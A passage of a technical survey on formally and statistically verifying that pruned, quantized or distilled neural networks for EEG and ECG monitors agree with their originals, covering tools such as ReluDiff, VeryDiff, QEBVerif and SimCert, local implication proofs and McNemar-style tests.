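| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Linear bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Linear bounds and named differences | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On the same 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than an improved ReluDiff. For the aircraft networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, it proved 53 more of the 142 properties at ε = 0.01. On the largest digit network, with changes of up to 8 grey levels, a single pass without splitting gave an average bound of 1.30 instead of 3.80. Linear bounds alone made the result 1.59 times tighter and named differences alone 1.01 times, but together they made it 2.93 times tighter. This is plausible, because naming a difference helps little if its range is already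 very wide.

### Zonotopes and confident inputs

VeryDiff, the tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describes activations with zonotopes, in which every value is a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. An input x between 0 and 10 becomes 5 + 5e, where e is one of these unknowns. The original neuron from the first example then computes 9.5 + 9.5e and the compressed one 10 + 10e. The difference is 0.5 + 0.5e, which again lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by weights and adding offsets is exact in this form.

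An undecided ReLU requires a new unknown. If its input a lies between −2 and 6, its output always lies between 0.75a and 0.75a + 1.5. VeryDiff writes this output as 0.75a + 0.75 + 0.75e′, where e′ is the new unknown. The tool tracks three zonotopes, one for the original network, one for the compressed network and one for their difference. All three use the same unknowns, which preserves information about how they depend on each other. If VeryDiff can't find a proof, it splits the region, as ReluDiff does.

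ε-similarity can be read directly off the difference zonotope. To check same-class equivalence, VeryDiff solves a linear program, an optimization problem in which all the formulas are linear. It looks for the largest amount by which a rival class could win in the compressed network while the original still prefers its own class. If that amount is zero or less, the two networks always choose the same class.

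Joint bounds turned out not to help with same-class equivalence. Suppose the bounds show that compression lowers the margin by at most 0.3. Same-class equivalence includes signals with an original margin of 0, for which the bounds allow a compressed margin of −0.3, so they can't rule out a change of class. If the property covers only signals with an original probability of at least 0.9, the original margin is at least 2.2, so the same bounds prove the property by keeping the compressed margin at 1.9 or higher.

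*Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with several other tools, including α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. Its test networks include copies that developers pruned and sometimes retrained, a harder and more realistic test than changing weights from 32-bit to 16-bit. Its particle-physics networks classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive.

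| Property and networks | Other tool | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by other tool | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-similarity, aircraft | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| ε-similarity, aircraft | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| ε-similarity, digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Same class for confident inputs, particle physics | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 324 |

The speedup of over 300 times is a median over the problems that both tools solved, so it is based on at most 18 problems. The difference in the number of proofs is probably the better measure. On three of the particle-physics networks, both tools could prove agreement only for inputs to which the original gave a probability of at least 0.9999999. Such a guarantee would be almost worthless in a monitor. VeryDiff also found fewer counterexamples in some cases, such as on the digit networks, where it found 62 and α,β-CROWN found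 110. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as pruning or retraining moves the weights further from the original's.

None of these benchmarks contains an EEG or ECG network. The Swedish EEG network uses convolution and pooling, while ReluDiff and NeuroDiff handle only dense layers with ReLUs. Most of this difference can be removed by rewriting the network, because a convolution is a dense layer with many zero weights, and the larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). The number of inputs may be the bigger obstacle. Splitting works well for an aircraft network with 5 inputs, but halving the range of each of 2,048 EEG samples once would produce 2^2048 pieces. Paulsen and colleagues designed their method for control systems with few inputs and leave open whether splitting works as well elsewhere.

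### Exact methods and the difficulty of the problem

Once an undecided ReLU's state is fixed, it outputs either zero or its input. An exact method searches through the possible combinations of states instead of using loose bounds. With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2^k combinations. If all 40 neurons in the dense layer of the Swedish ECG network were undecided, that layer alone could have about a trillion combinations, not counting the convolution layer or the compressed copy.

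One kind of exact method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic statements at once. For each neuron with input a and output y, the developer writes

(a ≥ 0 and y = a) or (a < 0 and y = 0).

Further statements describe the rest of both networks, the input region and a violation of the property, such as a difference greater than ε. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the statements, those values include a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds.

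Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) replaces the "or" with a variable v that must be 0 or 1. With M as a number larger than any activation, the ReLU becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ M·v and y ≤ a + M·(1 − v).

These conditions force y to equal a when v is 1 and to be zero when v is 0. MILP solvers can discard many combinations at once, but exact comparison is still slow. In the tests in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, the tool MILPEquiv proved ε-similarity for 16 of the aircraft problems, while VeryDiff proved it for 150. On the problems both solved, VeryDiff was typically about 7,000 times faster.

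Proving ε-similarity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples in time polynomial in the networks' size. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that same-class equivalence is also coNP-complete, and that restricting it to confident inputs leaves it at least as hard. These results concern the worst case, so many practical problems may still be easy. One can also get around the difficulty by accepting a guarantee for only a stated share of the inputs, as SimCert does.

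### Networks that compute with integers

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can compare an original network with a copy that has rounded weights, but they assume that the activations remain real numbers. On a microcontroller, the activations are usually integers too. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a small example in which the largest output error is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the activations are rounded as well. An error bound of ε = 0.05 would therefore hold for the copy with only its weights rounded, but not for the copy that would run on the device.

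The tool QEBVerif accounts for both the rounding and the clipping of integer activations. Because activations are clipped at zero and at an upper limit, a compressed neuron's range before clipping can lie in six positions: below zero, between the limits, above the upper limit, across zero, across the upper limit, or across both. The original neuron's range has three possible positions, so there are eighteen combinations instead of the nine there would be without clipping.

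The tool first bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it passes the whole problem to a MILP solver, along with the bounds, which narrow the search. The combination is sound and complete, so with enough time it would settle every case. The input region contains only integer signals, much like those a device's converter produces.

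Zhang and colleagues tested integer versions of the aircraft networks and of five digit networks. For each digit network they posed 150 problems, using 30 images and values of ε from 1 to 8, and let every pixel change by up to 3 grey levels. The first stage alone, without the MILP solver, proved the following numbers:

| Hidden layers of the digit network | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
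| 1 layer of 100 neurons | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Depth seems to be a bigger problem than width. The network with two layers of 512 neurons is more than three times as large as the one with three layers of 100, but the tool proved more about it at every precision. This is encouraging for small monitors, since the Swedish ECG network has only one convolution layer and one dense layer before its logits.

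Two networks can be similar even when the tool fails to prove it. The largest digit network was 97.97% accurate before quantization and 98.01% accurate with 8 bits, yet the first stage proved only 27 of its 150 properties. Some of the others may be false, and for the rest the bounds were too loose. With more elaborate bounds, the tool sometimes proves less. On the aircraft networks with 4 bits and the smallest regions, its more elaborate version proved none of 25 properties, while plain separate analysis proved 15.

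QEBVerif bounds the change only in the logit of the class that the original predicts, and ReluDiff's experiments also check a single class. This doesn't guarantee that a monitor's decision stays the same. Even if the seizure logit falls by at most 0.2, the compressed network can miss the seizure because the "no seizure" logit has risen by 2. To apply the 2ε rule, a developer has to bound every logit.

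### Reusing the original's proof

A developer may already have proved a property of the original network, for example that it classifies every signal near a recorded seizure as a seizure. Proving the same property for the compressed network would show that the two agree on all of those signals. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) speeds up this second proof by reusing parts of the first.

Their method searches for a counterexample by fixing the states of the ReLUs one at a time. Suppose it finds that no counterexample exists for the original network when neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all off. It then removes unneeded conditions and may find that neuron 1 being off is enough to rule one out. The smallest set of conditions that still leads to a contradiction is called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

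Compression changes the weights, so the contradiction may no longer hold. The tool rechecks it with the compressed network's weights, which is quick because the core is small. If it still holds, the search can skip every combination in which neuron 1 is off, which is half of all combinations. The method works for pruned as well as quantized copies, because pruning only removes neurons and each remaining neuron still has a counterpart in the original. Li and Li report that many cores still held after compression in aircraft and digit networks, and that reusing them shortened verification considerably.

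This approach can't help where the original is not robust, because there is no proof to reuse.

### Distilled networks

Most of these tools rely on matching layers, which a distilled student may not have. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff need the same layers in both networks. VeryDiff needs the same number of layers but can pad a narrower layer with zeros. QEBVerif compares a network only with its own quantized version, and MUC-G4 needs every neuron in the copy to have a counterpart in the original.

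For a student with a different number of layers, a developer can use MILPEquiv or NNEquiv, which analyse the two networks without comparing their weights. *Revisiting Differential Verification* lists comparing students with their teachers as a known use of both tools. A general verifier such as α,β-CROWN can also analyse the two networks joined into one. These methods are slower than VeryDiff. NNEquiv proved 37 of the aircraft problems and none of the digit problems, while VeryDiff proved 150 and 352 respectively.

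VeryDiff can compare a student with its teacher if they have the same number of layers, but analyzing the two networks together may help little. Unless the student's weights happen to be close to the teacher's, the difference between the networks is no easier to bound than their separate outputs. A pruned or quantized copy is therefore much easier to compare with its original than a distilled student, even if all three are equally accurate.

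## Proving that the compressed network is right whenever the original is

ε-similarity and same-class equivalence treat all disagreements alike. A copy that catches a seizure the original missed violates same-class equivalence just as much as a copy that misses a seizure the original caught. Local implication is one-sided. If the compressed network is right on every signal in an input region on which the original is right, the region contains no harmful flips, although it may contain beneficial ones.

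Baninajjar and colleagues developed a way to prove local implication, meaning that the compressed network is right wherever the original is within a region around a recorded input. They described it in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) and applied it to their per-patient EEG and ECG networks. Local implication can hold even where neither network is robust. Suppose a positive margin means that a network detects the seizure, the original's margin ranges from −1 to 1 in the region around a recorded seizure, and the compressed network's margin is always 0.2 higher. Both networks miss the seizure in part of the region, so both fail a robustness check. But the compressed network's margin is positive wherever the original's is, so local implication holds.

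### From probabilities to margins

The method starts from a ratio of probabilities. The output margin of a network for classes i and j is

output margin = pᵢ / pⱼ,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the softmax probabilities of the two classes. The seizure with a probability of about 0.85 has an output margin of about 5.5. The relative output margin compares two networks on the same signal by dividing one output margin by the other. With a prime for the compressed network, it is

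relative output margin = (p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ) / (pᵢ / pⱼ).

The local relative output margin is the set of all values that this quotient takes in an input region. If i is the correct class and the smallest value in the set is at least 1, the compressed network favours the correct class at least as strongly as the original does on every signal in the region, so it is right whenever the original is.

Taking the logarithm removes softmax from the problem. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the logits z:

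pᵢ / pⱼ = e^(zᵢ) / e^(zⱼ) = e^(zᵢ − zⱼ).

The exponent is the ordinary margin. Dividing two such powers subtracts their exponents, which gives

ln(relative output margin) = (z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ) = compressed margin − original margin.

If the original's margin is 1.7 and the copy's is 2.0, the relative output margin is e^0.3, or about 1.35. A relative output margin of at least 1 means that the copy's margin is at least as large as the original's. With five classes of heartbeat, this must hold for the correct class against each of the four incorrect classes.

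### The linear program

To prove the implication for a recorded window, the method looks for the signal in the region on which the copy does worst relative to the original. With c for the correct class and j for a rival, it has to

minimize (z′_c − z′_j) − (z_c − z_j)

under three conditions. Both networks receive the same signal, no sample of that signal differs from the recording by more than δ, and the logits are those that the two networks compute from it. The two networks can have different layers, so the method also works for distilled students, unlike ReluDiff and NeuroDiff.

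The ReLUs make an exact solution too slow, so Baninajjar and colleagues relax them. Suppose the input a of an undecided ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The relaxation lets the output y be any number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against a, these conditions enclose a triangle. VeryDiff's region has the same upper edge, but its lower edge is parallel to the upper one, so the region has twice the area.

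The pooling steps in the EEG network also need a relaxation. If activation a lies between 2 and 5 and activation b lies between 1 and 4, their maximum is at least a, at least b and at most a + b − 1. The upper bound holds because the smaller activation is at least 1.

All the conditions are now linear, so a standard solver can find the exact minimum of the relaxed problem. *SafeDeep* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) had already used linear programs to check the robustness of single networks. Every real signal satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true one. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves the implication. A negative one is inconclusive, because the true minimum may also be negative or the relaxation may be too loose. Running the program with the two networks swapped and reversing the sign of the result gives an upper bound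 on the difference.

The program links the two networks only through their shared input, so its bounds can be loose even when a network is compared with an exact duplicate of itself. For a ReLU whose input can range from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows outputs between 0 and 0.5 when the input is 0. The program can then assign 0 to one network and 0.5 to its duplicate, although the real outputs are always equal. ReluDiff follows matching neurons and would find no difference. Its approach may therefore give tighter bounds for pruned and quantized copies that stay close to the original.

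### Same decision, failed proof

Suppose a seizure has a margin of 8 in the original network and 3 in the compressed one. The seizure probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.95, so both networks detect it easily. But the difference between the margins is 3 − 8 = −5, so the proof fails.

The test fails because it requires more than local implication, as Baninajjar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It requires the margin not to shrink. The footnote also gives a weaker test that matches the definition:

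minimize z′_c − z′_j, subject to z_c − z_j > 0.

This finds the copy's smallest margin among the signals that the original classifies correctly. In the example it is 3, so the proof succeeds. Four hypothetical seizure windows show how the tests differ, if each margin is roughly constant over the region:

| Original margin | Compressed margin | Is the copy right whenever the original is? | Stronger test | Weaker test |
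|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Yes | +5, succeeds | Succeeds |
| 8 | 3 | Yes | −5, fails | Succeeds |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | No | −1, fails | Fails |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | Yes, because the original is wrong | +0.4, succeeds | Succeeds |

In the last row, both networks miss the seizure. The implication holds, but it does nothing for the patient.

With the same relaxation, the weaker test proves everything that the stronger one does. The stronger test's one advantage is that its proofs hold for any operating threshold the two networks share. If the copy's margin for "seizure" is never lower than the original's, the copy flags every seizure signal that the original flags, whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.99. The weaker test covers only the threshold written into it. At a threshold of 0.96, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.2, the original, with a margin of 8, would still flag the seizure, but the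 copy, with a margin of 3, would not.

A failed stronger test can still be useful if the developer keeps the value it produces, which limits how far compression can lower the margin. Suppose compression lowers the margin by at most 5, and a separate check shows that the original's margin is at least 8 throughout the region. The copy's margin is then at least 3, so the implication still holds. But the paper's experiments only count whether the value is at least zero.

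One of these experiments shows how many true implications the stronger test can miss. It compares three networks for handwritten digits. One had ordinary training and the other two trained on deliberately disturbed images, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and 0.3 on the same scale as δ. At δ = 0.001, standard verifiers proved that each network was right on every signal in every region tested. All three therefore imply each other everywhere, and a perfect method would score 100% in every direction. The stronger test proved far fewer:

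| If this network is right… | …ordinary is right | …0.1-trained is right | …0.3-trained is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57% | 57% |
| 0.1-trained | 0% | – | 42% |
| 0.3-trained | 1% | 20% | – |

The networks make identical decisions in these regions, so Baninajjar and colleagues' interpretation of the results, that equally robust networks can behave differently, holds only for the margins. The margins did give some indication of how the networks handle larger disturbances. At δ = 0.04, verifiers could prove only 17% of images robust for the ordinary network, 29% for the 0.1-trained one and 87% for the 0.3-trained one, which ranks the networks in the same order as the table. The stronger test is therefore better for measuring how much confidence a copy has lost than for deciding whether it is safe to use.

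### Chains of copies

Developers often compress a network in stages, for example by pruning it and then quantizing the result. Baninajjar and colleagues state that their proofs can be chained across such stages. If the method proves that the pruned network is right whenever the original is, and that the final network is right whenever the pruned one is, it will also prove that the final network is right whenever the original is, as long as all the proofs cover the same region.

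For the true margins, this is simple arithmetic:

m_A − m_C = (m_A − m_B) + (m_B − m_C).

If both brackets are positive on every signal, their sum is too. But the theorem is about the relaxed bounds, which can be negative even when the true minimum is positive. Its published proof is a single line that refers to another theorem.

The claim holds for this method all the same. For any given signal, the relaxation allows each network's margin to lie anywhere between a lowest value L and a highest value H. Because the networks share only the signal, the program for A and B looks for the smallest value of L_A − H_B. For A and C, the corresponding difference is

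L_A − H_C = (L_A − H_B) + (H_B − L_B) + (L_B − H_C).

The two proofs show that the first and last brackets are positive on every signal, and the middle one can't be negative, so the total is positive. The argument requires the same relaxation of B in both programs, so it doesn't automatically apply to tools such as ReluDiff, whose bounds depend on the particular pair of networks. Even with those tools, if both implications have been proved, the third follows logically without another run.

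A chain can also fail when a direct comparison would succeed. If pruning lowers a margin by 1 and quantization-aware training then raises it by 2, the final copy has a larger margin than the original, but the stronger test fails at the pruning step.

### What a shared input gains

Bounding the two margins separately and subtracting the results loses precision, as it did for the tools that compare outputs. In the example at the start of this section, the lower bound on the difference would be −1.8, although the copy's margin is always 0.2 higher than the original's.

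Baninajjar and colleagues prove that the exact joint minimum is never lower than the one obtained by separate analysis. Baninajjar's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision Making* (2026), describes the joint guarantees as strictly tighter, although the two are equal if the copy's lowest margin and the original's highest happen to occur on the same signal. In the experiments, the joint bounds were closer together in all 16 comparisons. For the digit networks at δ = 0.01, the average bounds on the compressed margin minus the original margin were:

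| Compressed network | Separate analysis | Joint analysis | Reduction in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | −6.84 to 3.14 | −2.64 to −1.06 | 84% |
| Quantized | −5.20 to 5.17 | −0.68 to 0.65 | 87% |
| Distilled | 12.37 to 26.00 | 14.50 to 23.92 | 31% |

For the pruned network, joint analysis shrinks the range from 9.98 to 1.58. It shows that, for an average image, pruning lowered the margin by between 1.06 and 2.64, whereas separate analysis leaves open whether pruning raised or lowered it. The pruned network is therefore still right wherever the original's margin is above 2.64. With separate analysis, that threshold would be 6.84.

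Joint analysis helps distilled networks least, probably because a student's margin follows its teacher's less closely. On small colour photographs at the same δ, the analysis reduced the range for distilled networks by only 7%.

The bounds in the quantized row are probably quite loose because of the relaxation. At δ = 0.001, the joint bounds for the quantized digit network were −0.023 and −0.010, so rounding had hardly changed the margin. At δ = 0.01, the range was about 100 times as wide and almost centred on zero. Some of the widening may be real, but loose ReLU bounds would produce the same pattern even if the two networks were nearly identical.

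Checking one digit image on a laptop took 15 to 18 seconds for pruned and quantized networks and about 7 seconds for distilled ones. The original networks had seven layers of 200 neurons, and the distilled ones had a single layer of 20. Checking a colour photograph took up to 44 seconds. These times are acceptable for a few hundred chosen windows, but not for long recordings. At 15 seconds per window, checking one day of EEG in four-second windows would take nearly four days.

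### Results on seizure and arrhythmia networks

Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, an earlier version of the same work, give the average accuracy of the per-patient networks and its standard deviation:

| Version | EEG (CHB-MIT) | ECG (MIT-BIH) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% ± 14.8 | 92.2% ± 9.1 |
| Pruned | 84.1% ± 17.2 | 90.7% ± 10.9 |
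| 16-bit integers | 81.6% ± 14.8 | 91.9% ± 10.1 |
| 8-bit integers | 80.9% ± 15.0 | 91.8% ± 10.1 |
| 4-bit integers | 85.1% ± 15.1 | 90.9% ± 10.7 |
| Distilled (temperature 5) | 71.6% ± 8.7 | 89.7% ± 11.2 |

The differences in accuracy between patients are much larger than the average effect of pruning or quantization. An EEG network one standard deviation below the mean is about 71% accurate. Pruning lowered the average accuracy by 1.6 points and increased the spread, which suggests that it hurt some patients' networks much more than others.

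In the EEG quantization results, the 4-bit copies were more accurate than the 8-bit and 16-bit ones, which is odd because 4-bit rounding is far coarser. Rounding to 16 bits shifts a weight by at most about 0.0015% of the largest weight, which can hardly explain a loss of four percentage points. Each patient had about 50 test windows, so four points is only about two windows per patient, and chance may have played a part. The conversion software may also have changed something besides the rounding.

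For each patient, the researchers took the correctly classified test windows and tried to prove the implication in both directions. They used δ values of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 for EEG, and 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.4 for ECG. They show the share of windows proved at each δ only as box plots across patients, without a table of percentages. The share fell as δ grew, either because the margins really did cross somewhere in the larger regions or because the relaxation became looser. The direction that they proved more often was:

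| Compressed network | EEG | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | Copy right, so original right | Copy right, so original right |
| Quantized | Copy right, so original right | Copy right, so original right |
| Distilled | Copy right, so original right | Original right, so copy right |

For verification-friendly networks, which the same group prunes in a way that makes proofs easier, the two directions were closer to equal.

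### Which direction a device needs

A developer who has validated the original needs to know that the copy is right whenever the original is. This rules out harmful flips, so if it held for every seizure window, the copy would detect at least as many as the original. For pruned and quantized networks, the researchers more often proved the converse, that the original is right whenever the copy is, which rules out beneficial flips. The converse doesn't protect patients, because it would still hold if the copy missed half of the seizures that the original detects.

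These results don't show that pruned and quantized copies miss more seizures either. The stronger test can succeed in both directions on the same window only if the margins are equal. When it succeeds in the converse direction, the copy's margin is lower than or equal to the original's throughout the region. The copy may still be right whenever the original is, which is what a device needs, as when the original's margin is 8 and the copy's is 3. The weaker test could settle many of these cases. Baninajjar and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning the medical experiments with the weaker test should be fairly easy, and it would probably be the most useful next step.

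The direction may also depend more on the size of the logits than on the quality of the decisions. Halving all of a network's logits halves its margins, but it changes no decision at a probability threshold of 0.5. It doesn't make the network less robust either, because noise moves the halved logits half as far. Yet the halved copy would count as worse under the stronger test on every window that the original classifies correctly. Pruning deletes weights, so it may shrink the logits in a similar way. The 2024 version cited the smaller margins as evidence that pruning and quantization usually make decisions worse, in contrast to earlier studies that had found compressed networks about as robust as their originals. That conclusion seems too strong without a correction for the scale of the logits.

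The same problem affects the encouraging result for distilled ECG networks. That result is in the direction a device needs, and each window proved this way has a guarantee for its region. But the students were less accurate on average than their teachers (89.7% compared with 92.2% at temperature 5), so their larger margins don't mean they made better decisions overall. The distilled digit network had margins at least 14.5 higher than the original's on average, which means that its output margins were about two million times as large. Most of that difference is probably scale, because a student is very unlikely to be two million times as reliable.

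The percentages are also harder to interpret because they cover only correctly classified windows, and the paper doesn't specify which network had to be correct. If both did, the selection removed every recorded window on which compression had caused a harmful flip. For the distilled EEG networks this could be many windows, because a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 71.6% requires harmful flips on at least 14% of windows on average. If only the original had to be correct, those windows count as unproved, along with windows on which the margin shrank without a flip. The percentages also combine seizure windows with ordinary ones, so a high share of proofs could come mostly from ordinary EEG.

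### How large the regions are

The paper gives δ in the units of the networks' inputs and doesn't convert it to microvolts or millivolts. If the digit images' pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A region with δ = 0.001 therefore contains no other image that an 8-bit file could store.

For EEG, the size of δ in microvolts depends on how the researchers scaled the signal. If an input of 1 stood for 500 microvolts, the largest δ, 0.002, would be 1 microvolt. Even rounding the input to 8 bits over a range of ±500 microvolts can move a sample by almost 2 microvolts, so the rounded signal could fall outside the region. If the inputs were in microvolts, a δ of 0.002 would be far too small to cover any realistic noise.

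If the ECG values are in millivolts, the smallest δ, 0.005, is about one step of the converter used for MIT-BIH, which divided a range of 10 millivolts into 2,048 levels. The largest, 0.4, is wide enough that the region around a flat line would include the faint ventricular fibrillation described earlier, which measures 0.1 millivolts from trough to peak. The method assumes that the recorded window's label is correct for every signal in the region, but these two rhythms need opposite decisions. The other three values double each time, so 0.4 may be a misprint for 0.04, although 0.4 appears in both the text and the plots.

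A developer should therefore base δ on the device's noise. Recording the same steady signal through several electrodes would show how many microvolts of noise to expect, and applying the network's scaling would convert that figure into δ. A cardiologist or neurologist could then check that a disturbance of that size never changes the correct label.

Larger networks would make such regions harder to cover. The originals in these experiments have only a few filters and 40 dense neurons, and proofs already became rarer as δ grew. Every further layer adds undecided ReLUs, each with its own triangle. The method doesn't fit some newer designs. FEMBA, the EEG network that 8-bit rounding severely degraded, multiplies activations that both depend on the signal, but the relaxation covers only piecewise-linear functions.

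## Guarantees for a stated share of inputs

A proof about every signal in a region fails if the compressed network's decision differs from the original's on even one signal, however unlikely. A developer can instead try to show that the two networks agree on all but a small share of inputs. The simplest way is to run both on a sample of recordings and count how often their decisions differ.

### What a sample without flips shows

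Suppose the networks agree on all of 3,000 independent windows. The true flip rate p could still be above zero, because the chance of drawing 3,000 windows without a flip is

(1 − p)^3000.

If the compressed network flips the original's decision on a share p of windows, the chance of seeing no flips in 3,000 windows falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A developer who sees none can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of windows flip. For n windows without a flip, the limit is roughly 3/n. If three of the 3,000 windows had flipped, the limit would be about 0.26%.

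A monitor that reads consecutive eight-second windows makes 10,800 decisions a day, so a limit of 0.1% on the flip rate still allows about 11 flips a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need to test about 32,000 independent windows without a flip.

Windows from the same patient are not independent. Suppose compression harms one patient in 20 and flips the decisions on 10% of that patient's windows. The average flip rate is then 0.5%, but a sample of 23 patients has a 31% chance of including no affected patients. The developer would then see no flips, however many windows each patient contributes, and wrongly conclude that the rate is tiny.

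Counting patients is safer. If none of 23 patients has a flip, the 95% upper limit on the share of affected patients is about 12%. Clinical trials of seizure detectors are often no larger. According to *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a phase 3 trial needs at least 20 patients with seizures and 30 recorded seizures. If a compressed network kept all 30 alarms, the 95% upper limit on the share of alarms it loses in general would still be 9.5%, even if the seizures were independent.

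### Testing whether the copy is worse

If some windows do flip, the developer needs to know whether the copy is worse or just different. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the flips. With b harmful flips and c beneficial ones, it computes

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If harmful and beneficial flips are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Fifteen harmful flips and five beneficial ones give a result of 5, which is evidence of a real loss.

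Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test for compressed language models. It treats each flip as a fair coin toss, and the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found exact versions too cautious and favoured a version that counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives 1.3% here.

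The developer should run the test separately on seizure windows and ordinary ones. In the earlier equal-accuracy example, harmful and beneficial flips balance, so the test gives zero over all 10,000 windows. On the 500 seizure windows alone, where sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it gives at least 50.

A result below 3.84 doesn't show that the networks are equally good. Three harmful flips and one beneficial flip give a result of 1, but four flips are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. In a non-inferiority test, the developer must instead show that the loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, such as two percentage points of sensitivity.

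Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of cases this takes:

n ≈ 6.18 · (share of cases that flip) / margin².

If the copy is truly no worse than the original, this many cases give a non-inferiority test an 80% chance of success. Singh uses the formula for two-sided equivalence, which requires the copy to be neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. With the same number of cases, an equivalence test has only a 60% chance of success because it can fail on either side.

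If 5% of seizures trigger an alarm in only one of the two networks, a margin of two percentage points requires about 770 independent seizures. The 198 seizures in CHB-MIT could support a margin of about four points at best.

Few developers set a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original and found no such margin in any of them.

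The margin is a clinical choice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* set it at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. For a seizure monitor, that would allow up to one more missed seizure for every 20 that occur. Another option is to use disagreement between experts as the standard, as *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does for newborn seizure detectors.

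Non-inferiority results, unlike proofs of local implication, can't be chained. If pruning lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points and quantization lowers it by another 1.5, each step is within a two-point margin but the final copy is not. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". It appeared regularly in the paper's simulations of successive software updates when the approval policy did not control its error rate. Each new copy should therefore be compared with the original.

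These tests also assume independent cases. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a correction for several answers from the same person, which would also suit several windows from the same patient. For each patient, the developer subtracts beneficial from harmful flips and divides by the number of windows to get a net loss d. The test is then

(sum of all d)² / (sum of all d²).

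Suppose 20 patients contribute 100 windows each. One has 15 harmful flips, and five others have one beneficial flip each. The ordinary McNemar statistic is 5, but the corrected statistic is 0.43 because all the harmful flips come from one patient. This is not good evidence that the copy is worse for patients in general. However, that patient lost correct decisions in 15 of 100 windows, so the developer should also check each patient's results.

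### How SimCert bounds the share

SimCert, the tool by Li and colleagues, proves that the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of an input region, measured by volume. A signal drawn uniformly at random from the region therefore satisfies this limit with a probability of at least γ. Li and colleagues call γ a confidence level, but it is a proven share of the region, not the statistical confidence, such as 95%, attached to an estimate from a sample.

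SimCert analyzes both networks together, using the same kind of linear bounds as NeuroDiff, and replaces each pruned neuron with a zero so that the layers still line up. Its procedure for pruned networks assumes the remaining weights are unchanged. If the developer has retrained the pruned copy, the tool would also have to account for the differences in those weights.

The result is a pair of linear formulas, L and U, that enclose the output difference for every signal in the region. A worst-case proof requires U never to exceed ε and L never to fall below −ε. SimCert instead limits how often either happens:

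share within ε ≥ 1 − P(U > ε) − P(L < −ε).

Each formula is a weighted sum of the input values. If those values vary independently, their effects partly cancel and extreme sums are rare. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. The probability that a sum exceeds its average by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / R),

where R adds up the squares of the ranges over which each term can vary. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of the sum and a maximum deviation M:

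exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already used Hoeffding's inequality to check the robustness of single networks. Accepting a risk of 0.01% enlarged the provable radius by 76% for a two-layer network for digits, but by only 11% for a seven-layer network for colour photographs. SimCert applies the idea to the difference between two networks and uses Bernstein's inequality instead.

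### A worked example

Li and colleagues illustrate the change with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an ε of 0.5. The formulas are

L = 0.09x − 0.45 and U = 0.03x + 0.40.

Bernstein's inequality raises the guaranteed share from 0.139 to 0.236. But one can calculate the share directly. U is never above 0.43, so it never exceeds 0.5. L falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556, which is 22.2% of the range. The output difference is therefore within ε for at least 77.8% of inputs:

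| Method | Limit on P(U > 0.5) | Limit on P(L < −0.5) | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.139 |
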